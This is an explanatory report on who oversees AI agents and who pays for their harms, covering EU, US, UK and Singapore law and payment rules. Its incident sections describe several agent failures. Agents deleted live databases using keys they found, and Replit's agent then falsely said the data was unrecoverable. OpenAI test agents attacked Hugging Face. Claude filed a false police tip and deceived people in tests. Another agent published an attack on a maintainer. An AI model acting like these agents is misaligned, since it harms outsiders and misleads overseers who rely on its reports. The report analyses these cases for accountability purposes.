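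The false police tip was much less serious, but it is closer to what an ordinary browser agent routinely does. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder that had a form for witnesses. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

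The instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A rule in the browser software that blocked every submission would have prevented the tip, but it would also have reduced the kinds of task that could be tested.

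The police system treated the tip as spam, and nobody noticed it for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, since no detective acted on the tip, but this was because of the spam filter. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

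Outside testers have had the same trouble. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos used false identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

Software companies normally keep a test database, which programmers may break, separate from the production database, which holds customers' real records. Several AI agents have wrongly deleted production databases.

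In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out Replit's coding agent, wrote on X that it had deleted his production database. He had told it to make no changes, and that instruction was his only protection. The agent then told him, falsely, that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it himself. Replit built the agent and also hosted the database, so it could have set a firm limit without another company's help. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that Replit would start separating test and production databases automatically.

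The roles were split among more companies in April 2026, when an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS was the deployer. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code and used it to delete the database and its backups.

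Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, publicly blamed Cursor, Claude and his hosting company. Many readers blamed Crane, and the article's headline comes from one of them.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it, but PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each have limited it in advance. PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. Cursor's software sat between the model and the command, so it could have paused before the deletion. Railway accepted an order to destroy a customer's database and its backups without asking for confirmation. Anthropic supplied the model that used the key, but the company had no way to know what the key gave access to.

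Railway's usual delay on deletions would probably have protected the most people. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the agent had used an older interface that lacked the delay, and that the company had since added it. A delay works whether the order comes from an agent, a tired employee or a thief, and the platform doesn't have to recognise which. Railway also recovered the data, but in the meantime the car-rental firms had customers at the counter and couldn't see their bookings.

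The separation of test and production systems remains a weak point. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer whose agent, running on Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. The agent reported the destruction and accepted the blame, but backups restored only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished television season.

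Lemkin had given a clear instruction, and Crane was using a well-known product for routine work. Neither was doing anything that would have surprised the product's makers. This weakens the case for leaving the duty of oversight with the deployer or user, even though in all of these cases they had granted the access and had the most to lose.

### An agent that attacked a stranger

A person who never chose to use an agent has even less control over it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's code contribution on GitHub because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, looked up Shambaugh's past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh described this in a series of blog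 posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

Shambaugh could see the article and close the contribution, but he couldn't stop the agent or find its owner. GitHub requires a human to be responsible for each automated account, but this didn't help him because the account didn't publicly identify that person. GitHub could have suspended the account, though it would have had to judge a dispute between the agent and a GitHub user.

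The agent's operator eventually wrote to Shambaugh, still anonymously, and called the project a social experiment. The agent had kept running for six days after it published the article. The operator had switched among models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider looking at its own share of the traffic might have seen a request to research a programmer and another to draft a blog post, neither of which is obviously a problem.

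This is one incident, told mainly by the person it harmed, and no one can check the operator's account. Still, it shows that a user can defeat provider monitoring without meaning to do anything wrong. It also shows the limits of making the user responsible for oversight, since the operator was the only person who could cap and stop the agent throughout, and was barely paying attention to it.

### Why *Agents of Chaos* left the blame open

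Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such failures in *Agents of Chaos*, published the same month. They gave agents email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers used the agents for two weeks, some helpfully and some to cause trouble. The study describes eleven cases in detail.

In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to someone else's agent and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner lost the email setup, but the message was still on the mail company's server. In another case, an agent refused to reveal someone's social security number but forwarded the full email containing it. Two agents answered each other for more than a week, wasting computing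 resources. The case Perez described, in which an agent obeyed a stranger because he had copied its owner's display name, also comes from this study.

Shapira and her co-authors consider five candidates for who was at fault for the wiped email setup: the researcher who made the request, the agent that carried it out, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers whose software let the agent run any command, and the provider whose training produced a model so easily persuaded. They don't settle on one. The damage would not have happened without the contribution of each, and nobody had decided beforehand whose instructions the agent should follow when its owner and a stranger wanted different things.

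Their caution makes sense if the question is who to blame, but it is easier to say who could have prevented the damage. The owner and the software's developers could both have stopped the agent from running destructive commands at a stranger's request. The model provider could only have made such behaviour less likely, and the stranger had no duty to protect someone else's email. That leaves two of the five candidates, the owner and the developers, without deciding between them.

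The study shows that a few people with ordinary access can cause agents to fail like this within two weeks. It can't establish how often such failures happen in normal use, because the researchers were looking for failures and picked the most instructive ones.

### The gaps between seeing and stopping

The table answers the same questions for the five cases with the clearest record.

| Case | Could see it | Could cap it | Could halt it | Who noticed, and when | Who bore the loss |
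|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI; Hugging Face on its own servers | OpenAI; Hugging Face on its own servers | OpenAI; Hugging Face could only cut off access | Hugging Face within about two days; OpenAI traced it nine days after it began | Hugging Face and some of its users |
| Anthropic's four security tests | Anthropic | Anthropic and its test partner | Anthropic | Anthropic, up to seven months later | The organisations attacked |
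| False police tip | Anthropic; the police, after submission | Anthropic | Anthropic, only before submission | Anthropic, after 72 days | Philadelphia police, slightly |
| PocketOS deletion | Cursor's software; Railway | PocketOS, Cursor and Railway | Nobody, in nine seconds | PocketOS, after the deletion | PocketOS and its customers |
| Attack on Shambaugh | The operator; in part, GitHub and several model providers | The operator | The operator; GitHub, by suspending the account | Shambaugh, after publication; the agent ran for six more days | Shambaugh |

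**The party that sees the harm often can't stop the agent.** Hugging Face protected its own servers by cutting off access on 13 July, but the agents were still running. Six days later, agents in OpenAI's tests broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Shambaugh was in the same position on a smaller scale, since rejecting the agent's code triggered its response.

**The party that can stop the agent often doesn't hear about the harm.** OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time, yet on 17 July it was asking Hugging Face about the intrusion as a worried customer. Hugging Face's investigation had already found the address of OpenAI's package service, which Hugging Face reported when the companies finally compared notes. A known contact for reports about agents, with a duty to reply, might have saved several days. The same gap existed inside OpenAI, where responders knew about the message board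 in June but their leaders did not understand its importance in July.

It is harder to prove that each party assumed another was watching, because companies rarely write down their assumptions. Anthropic's security tests come closest to showing it. The partner built the environment, Anthropic ran its models there, and the instructions stated as fact that there was no internet connection. Somebody must have believed this, and apparently nobody checked until problems at other companies prompted a search. At PocketOS, the deployer relied on the agent and the host to refuse a catastrophic command, but the host carried out any command that came with a valid key.

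**Sometimes nobody can trace the agent.** Hugging Face had a large log of the attackers' actions but still didn't know which company to call. Shambaugh had the agent's name, account and published article but couldn't trace them to a person. An identifier attached to each request would have helped him if the operator had been willing to use one. It would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents were using other people's credentials and nobody had meant them to be on the internet. In such cases, the developer has to recognise its agents from its own logs.

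**Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it did.** OpenAI's shutdown could not make the copied code private again, and removing a malicious package does not help the 15 systems that have installed it. Deleted data could be restored where a usable copy had survived. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back because the hosting company still had a copy, but the developer in Antipov's account recovered only part. How much each recovered depended on what someone had decided, before the agent started, about where to keep the backups and whether the agent could delete them.

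## What does existing law require, and who pays for the harm?

Scott Shambaugh had no contract with anyone behind the agent that attacked him, so no usage policy or terms of service gave him a claim. For people in his position, any duty to oversee the agent or pay for the damage has to come from general law. The European Union has a detailed statute on oversight, but its main duties don't apply yet and will cover few of the agents people use every day. The rules on compensation are mostly older ones, written for careless people and defective goods, which courts and legislatures are now adapting to software that acts by itself.

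### What the EU requires of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the "provider" of an AI system and its deployer. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. For an agent, this is usually the agent developer, which may not have trained the model. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, but Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The traveller booking a holiday therefore has no duties as a deployer under the Act, although OpenAI's terms give them several.

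The main oversight duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The developer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

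Article 14 also requires the developer to help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness may not help much, judging by how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved. A firm limit on what the agent can do would help more. Article 14 doesn't list such a limit, but a regulator could ask for one because the article requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy.

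Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts lack that last kind of duty. Article 26 bars a deployer from carrying on after seeing a serious warning sign, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June.

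The company that trained the model has separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. It must document the model for firms that build on it, and the makers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires the company to monitor a particular agent at work.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes one as a system that takes in information from its environment and acts on it. In April, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents mainly under its rules for general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

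An agent can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or the safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list that includes screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. Both tests apply however powerful the model is. AAIF, an industry group for agent software, gives the example of an agent that summarises documents and may be subject to few duties until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Splitting the work among several agents probably won't avoid the rules, because the Commission's draft guidelines apply the same test to linked agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

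The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include booking hotels, maintaining databases or contributing code to a charting library, so the agents that deleted live data and the one that attacked Shambaugh would probably all have fallen outside Articles 14 and 26. A business that uses agents like these has much lighter duties. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since the 2026 amendments the Act has stated that the business need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Developers must also make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't help a booking site when no person reads the requests its servers receive.

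### How an agent's marketing can decide who is responsible

Companies sell many agents as able to do almost anything on a computer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service excluding those uses would not be enough if the advertising or examples promote them.

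OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies may not pass this test, because they permit many high-risk uses with human review instead of excluding them. But the guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

A developer that clearly rules out high-risk uses in everything it publishes can pass most of the responsibility to its customer. Under *Article 25*, a company takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The Commission's draft lists a third route, changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, which is the most important one for agents. An employer that buys a general office agent and uses it to reject job applicants could therefore become responsible for designing the oversight as well as carrying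 it out.

That employer would need to know a good deal about a product it didn't build. The 2026 amendments, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, therefore require the original developer to give the employer, as the new developer, technical documentation, targeted access for testing, and information about known limitations and ways of failing. But they keep an exemption for an original developer that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a warning bears some blame, though it would still have the heaviest duties and, under the exemption, couldn't demand the information it needs to carry them out.

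Article 25 also comes closest to covering platforms. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools or services "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must set out what information and technical access the developer will get. A job site that offers an API for recruitment agents might be such a supplier, but a site that an agent only visits through a browser probably isn't. None of these articles requires such a site to watch for agents or stop them.

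### A start date in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The amending regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. An employer whose recruitment agent goes wrong today therefore doesn't breach Article 26, but may well breach data protection or discrimination law.

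Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time but didn't fix what Raposo regards as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

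The transitional rules could lengthen the delay for some products. If a type and model of system is lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, further copies are exempt until the developer significantly changes the design. This test is easy to apply to a machine, but it is much less clear whether an agent's design changes significantly when its developer replaces the underlying model, as many do several times a year.

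### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore acted earlier, but issued advice rather than law. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework advises these organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. It also covers testing, monitoring and user training, and warns about automation bias.

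This advice fits ordinary agents better than the AI Act does, because it applies whether or not the task is on a list. A firm that followed it would probably have kept a key that could delete its live database out of a coding agent's reach. But the framework is voluntary and imposes no enforceable duty on platforms.

British regulators have mostly explained how existing law applies. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they develop or use handle personal data. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority said that under consumer law a business is responsible for an AI agent that deals with its customers much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent.

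Both regulators were thinking mainly of agents that businesses use, and they say much less about a customer's agent visiting a business. Platforms do have one relevant duty in that case, which predates agents. Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires any organisation that holds personal data to keep it reasonably secure. If an agent breaks in and copies customer records, the platform may have to explain how that was possible, whether or not it knew the intruder was an AI.

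### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

The United States has no general federal statute that assigns oversight of AI agents. Courts usually consider who should have been monitoring the agent only after someone has suffered a loss and sued. Nobody can sue the software itself, since it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

Agency law covers people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals). A principal is bound by what an agent does with actual authority, which the principal gave, or apparent authority, which an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's conduct. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act ratifies it and is bound by it too. The law firm FKKS expects American courts to apply these rules to AI agents.

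In the hotel case, the traveller gave actual authority only for a room under $250. The hotel could argue that a request from a signed-in customer with a valid card looked authorised. A traveller who notices the $600 charge and stays in the room anyway has probably ratified the booking.

One difficulty with this approach is that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. The traveller would do worse under that view. An employer can sometimes refuse to be bound when a human assistant exceeds clear instructions, but a tool has no instructions to exceed in this sense, so its user may be bound by whatever it does.

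The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form contracts without human review, points the same way. Its official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, though they allow courts to reconsider this if programs become more autonomous. The Act also lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system cancel the transaction if the system gave no chance to correct it, provided they act promptly and haven't used what they bought. This would help a person who typed 10 rooms instead of 1, but it is unclear whether it applies when the person's own agent made the error. Most booking sites also show a review page, which may count as a chance to correct the error even though the agent clicked past it.

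Lawyers often cite two narrow decisions as if they settled who is responsible for what an AI agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own words, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The case concerned information that a company gave its own customer, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

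In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which sells software for screening candidates. A federal court in California allowed his discrimination claims to proceed in 2024, on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The possible agent was the company, not its software. The court had not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

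Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues more broadly that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility by replacing an employee with software. He cites in support a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. That reasoning would be hard to reconcile with terms that make users responsible for confirming everything an agent does. But the ruling concerned statements that Google itself had published, and courts have not yet accepted Schneier's principle for agents acting on other companies' sites.

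### Negligence, and what AB 316 changes

In the United States, an outsider's most promising claim is usually negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and that breaching it caused foreseeable harm. FKKS expects courts to examine how a company chose its AI vendor, tested and monitored the agent, kept people involved and responded to incidents. The firm also expects the standard to rise as good practice becomes better known, so supervising an agent lightly might look reasonable today and negligent in a few years.

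Records of past incidents would matter a great deal in such a case. After 27 June, for instance, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had no reason to expect its test agents to leave their assigned environment. Cursor and Railway would now find it harder to call the deletion of a live database unforeseeable.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to include the model provider, the agent developer, the deployer and the user. It would not normally cover a platform that merely received the agent's requests.

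AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, which would make a defendant pay even if it had been careful. The victim still has to prove every part of the claim, and defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. They can no longer use the agent's own decision as a defence, but they may be able to argue that nobody could have predicted that decision. Courts will find it awkward to separate these two arguments, because a good lawyer will try to present the first as the second.

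Hawthorne, a lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to outsiders. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automatic checker let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If no better checker existed, a court might find that a developer using this one had taken reasonable care. Someone harmed by a missed command would then have no negligence claim against that developer.

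### When is an agent a defective product?

Product liability can avoid this problem because it depends on whether the product was defective rather than on the company's conduct, although American courts often still apply a reasonableness test. A victim who alleges a defective design usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. For an agent, a safer design could include a compulsory pause before it deletes a database or spends above a set amount. A victim can also allege that the company failed to warn about a known danger, such as prompt injection.

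American product liability law, however, developed around physical goods. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the leading restatement of the law defines a product mainly as tangible personal property. Courts have begun to allow some claims about the design of chatbots, and FKKS notes that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a similar theory. It is still unsettled whether an agent that a company runs on its own servers is a product.

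The economic loss rule further limits both negligence and product liability claims. In most American states, a person who has suffered only a financial loss, without injury or damage to property, usually can't recover it from a stranger through either kind of claim. If an agent's false reservations leave a hotel with empty rooms for a weekend, the hotel has lost money but its property is undamaged, so the rule would usually prevent it from recovering the loss.

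An outsider does have one advantage over the agent's own user, because the liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts bind only their customers. A court could order a provider to pay an outsider far more than the $240 a subscriber might get. The provider might then use an indemnity to recover the money from its customer, but that would be a dispute between the two of them.

### Why hacking laws fit agents badly

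If a person breaks into a company's servers, the company can use anti-hacking law against them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon relied on against Perplexity, applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. It works well enough against a user who tells an agent to break in, because the user intended the break-in.

The Act works badly when the agent itself chose the target. METR found that OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then took part in the attack. If employees had written this, a prosecutor would have good evidence of intent, and the law could attribute their intent to the company. But the agents were not employees or persons, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The Act also expressly rules out civil claims for negligent software design.

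Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who studies AI liability, points out that this leaves a gap. When an AI system does something that would be a crime if a human did it, nobody may be liable, because no human intended the act or can be shown to have been negligent.

Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar failure in copyright law. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and that agent sends out others that copy large amounts of protected material. The request was too general to make the user the copier. The user also did not know about the copying and could not closely supervise it, which weakens claims that the user contributed to it or was responsible for the agents that did it. The developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat observable features of the system as evidence about the people behind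 it, for example by using its pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent. Courts have not adopted this proposal.

The example may also understate what the law can do. A user who could have restricted the agent or switched it off had some ability to supervise it, and negligence doesn't require anyone to have intended the particular act. The law does have a gap for offences that depend on intent, but in cases of ordinary carelessness the harder problem is usually proving it.

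### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has answered several questions that American courts are still considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

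A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity and any ability to go on learning after release. A developer also stays responsible for defects caused by later updates under its control. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this. The defence looks weak for prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years.

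Under the directive, victims can sue the manufacturer, which for an agent will normally be its developer. They can also sue the maker of a defective component, which probably includes a model provider whose model caused the failure. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, so a victim in Lyon need not sue a Californian company in California. Where several companies are liable, each is liable for the whole loss. An online marketplace can be liable in some circumstances for a defective product sold through it, but the directive doesn't make a website liable merely because someone else's agent acted there.

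Proving a defect in a complex AI system could be nearly impossible for a private person, so the directive eases the burden in several ways:

- A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as an agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
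- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The second could give the AI Act more force once Article 14 applies, because a high-risk agent that people can't effectively stop may then be easier to prove defective.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and, for the first time, the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. A person can recover financial losses that result from covered damage, such as lost wages after an injury. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't qualify on their own.

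Lawmakers have traditionally left out purely financial losses because one mistake can spread them to many other businesses, as when a hotel's cancelled bookings reduce the takings of the restaurant next door. Making a manufacturer pay for all of them, even when it was not at fault, could expose it to almost unlimited claims, and businesses can often deal with the risk through contracts or insurance. Those reasons are respectable, but the exclusion leaves out much of the harm an agent is likely to cause, including the traveller's $350 overcharge.

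In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims bring claims based on fault, which can cover a wider range of losses. It would have let courts order disclosure and, in some cases, presume that a careless act had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore depend on national law, which differs considerably between countries. French law in principle compensates any loss that someone's fault caused, including a financial one, while German law generally doesn't compensate financial harm that one stranger carelessly causes another.

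### An outsider's claim under both systems

Suppose the traveller's agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, enters a small guesthouse's computer system and starts deleting files. The owner has never used an AI agent and hasn't agreed to anyone's terms. She loses her family photographs and the guesthouse's reservation records. She also loses a month of income because she can't tell who has booked. The agent also switches off a carbon monoxide alarm connected to the system, and a guest falls ill.

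| Loss | EU directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The guest's illness | Covered | Recoverable if the guest proves negligence or a defective product |
| Family photographs | Covered, as private data | Uncertain, because courts disagree on whether lost data is damaged property |
| Reservation records | Excluded, as professional data | Uncertain for the same reason |
| The month's income | Excluded, because it follows from the loss of professional data | Usually barred unless a court treats the lost records as property damage |

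In Europe, she and the guest could sue the agent's developer, and perhaps the model provider. Neither company could reduce what it owed by blaming the stranger who planted the instruction. If the agent is older than the new directive, she and the guest would have to rely on a 1985 law that wasn't written with software in mind. The new directive gives them no claim against the traveller, who didn't make the product and could be liable only under national rules on fault.

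In the United States, the guesthouse owner could also sue the traveller, but asking a popular product to find a hotel is hardly careless. The developer is a better target if it knew about prompt injection and let the agent act on strangers' systems without a check. In a Californian case, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The owner would still have to show what reasonable care required and how the developer's failure to take it led to the deletion, which could mean paying experts to examine records from several companies. That might cost more than the month's income she could win.

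In America, the model provider is likely to be the hardest defendant to hold liable, because it is furthest from the harm and can argue that the agent's developer chose the tools and permissions. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that the main gaps in liability concern model developers. The EU's rule on defective components gives European victims a more direct claim against the provider, though they would still need to show that the model itself was defective and not just the software around it.

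### Where compensation fails

The new European directive protects businesses poorly, because only natural persons can claim under it. If a company in the position of PocketOS's car-rental customers lost its bookings, it would have to base its claim on a contract or a national law on fault. So would the organisations that Claude attacked during Anthropic's tests, as far as European law applies to them. Agents regularly deal with businesses, since most platforms are companies and most of what an agent can damage there is business data.

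Harm to reputation also falls outside the directive. Shambaugh could consider a defamation claim, but he would have to prove that the statements were false and that somebody was at fault for publishing them, when the operator had barely been watching the agent. Shambaugh would also need the operator's name, which he doesn't have.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how scholars at Harvard use medieval English law on animals to think about agents without an obvious owner. They compare a risky system under human control to a dangerous dog, whose owner must confine it and pay for its bites. A risky system that nobody controls is like a wolf, and existing law may hold no one liable when it attacks. The article offers the Hugging Face attack as a version of this second case. But OpenAI built those agents, ran them on its own systems and eventually shut them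 down, so they seem closer to dangerous dogs that got out, and a clear rule on owners would cover them.

The comparison fits open-source agents better. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to protect volunteers from ruinous claims over work they give away. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the result. But if a private person downloads a free agent and connects it to a free model at home, there may be no manufacturer to sue. The person running the agent may not have been careless in a court's view, or may have no money to pay damages.

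A good claim is no use to a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm. AB 316 and the directive's presumptions help only once there is a defendant, and a court can't order a company to hand over its logs until someone has identified the company. Even Hugging Face, which had specialists and detailed logs, couldn't identify its attacker without OpenAI's help.

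## How do payment systems divide losses when an agent buys the wrong thing?

The traveller whose agent booked a $600 hotel room can dispute the charge with their bank, an option Scott Shambaugh lacked. Payment law and card-network rules already divide losses among cardholders, banks and merchants, usually without a lawsuit. Most of these rules depend on whether the cardholder authorised the payment. This is easy to decide when a card is stolen but much harder for the hotel room, because the traveller authorised the agent but didn't want what it bought.

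### The American rules

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the customer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* explains that the limit rises to $500 for customers who report later, with no limit on unauthorized transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first one. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote their PIN on the card, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary.

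But the limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. The definition, quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E*, excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, applies this exclusion to AI agents, even when they exceed what the customer intended.

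Objecting that software isn't "a person" probably wouldn't help the customer, because if the agent is only a tool, the customer made the transfer, and a customer's own transfer isn't unauthorised either. The CFPB has not directly addressed the question, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, protects the traveller more. It limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the cardholder owes nothing for unauthorised use that occurs after they notify the card issuer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines use as unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

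Cardholders can create apparent authority by failing to check and dispute charges. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express*, a federal appeals court held in 2004 that a company had given an employee apparent authority by repeatedly paying her unapproved charges without protest. A traveller who ignores several odd purchases by an agent may therefore find the next one harder to dispute. This gives users a legal reason to monitor their accounts, as OpenAI's terms already tell them to do.

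Credit card customers can also dispute a charge, even one they authorised, for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They normally do this by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Debit card customers have no equivalent right under Regulation E.

Businesses get less protection. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for wire transfers and commercial payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound even by an order nobody authorised. A company that lets an agent send such payments therefore has to set limits beforehand.

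### The European rules

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, in force since 2018, gives customers more time to report an unauthorised payment, up to 13 months. The bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day. Customers can lose up to €50 if someone used a lost or stolen card, but they can lose the full amount if they were grossly negligent. As in the United States, a payment the customer consented to counts as authorised.

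For most online payments, European rules also require the bank to check the customer's identity in two independent ways and to tie the approval to one amount and one payee. The directive has exemptions, but a traveller in Lyon would often see the price on their phone before paying, and approving it out of habit would still count as consent.

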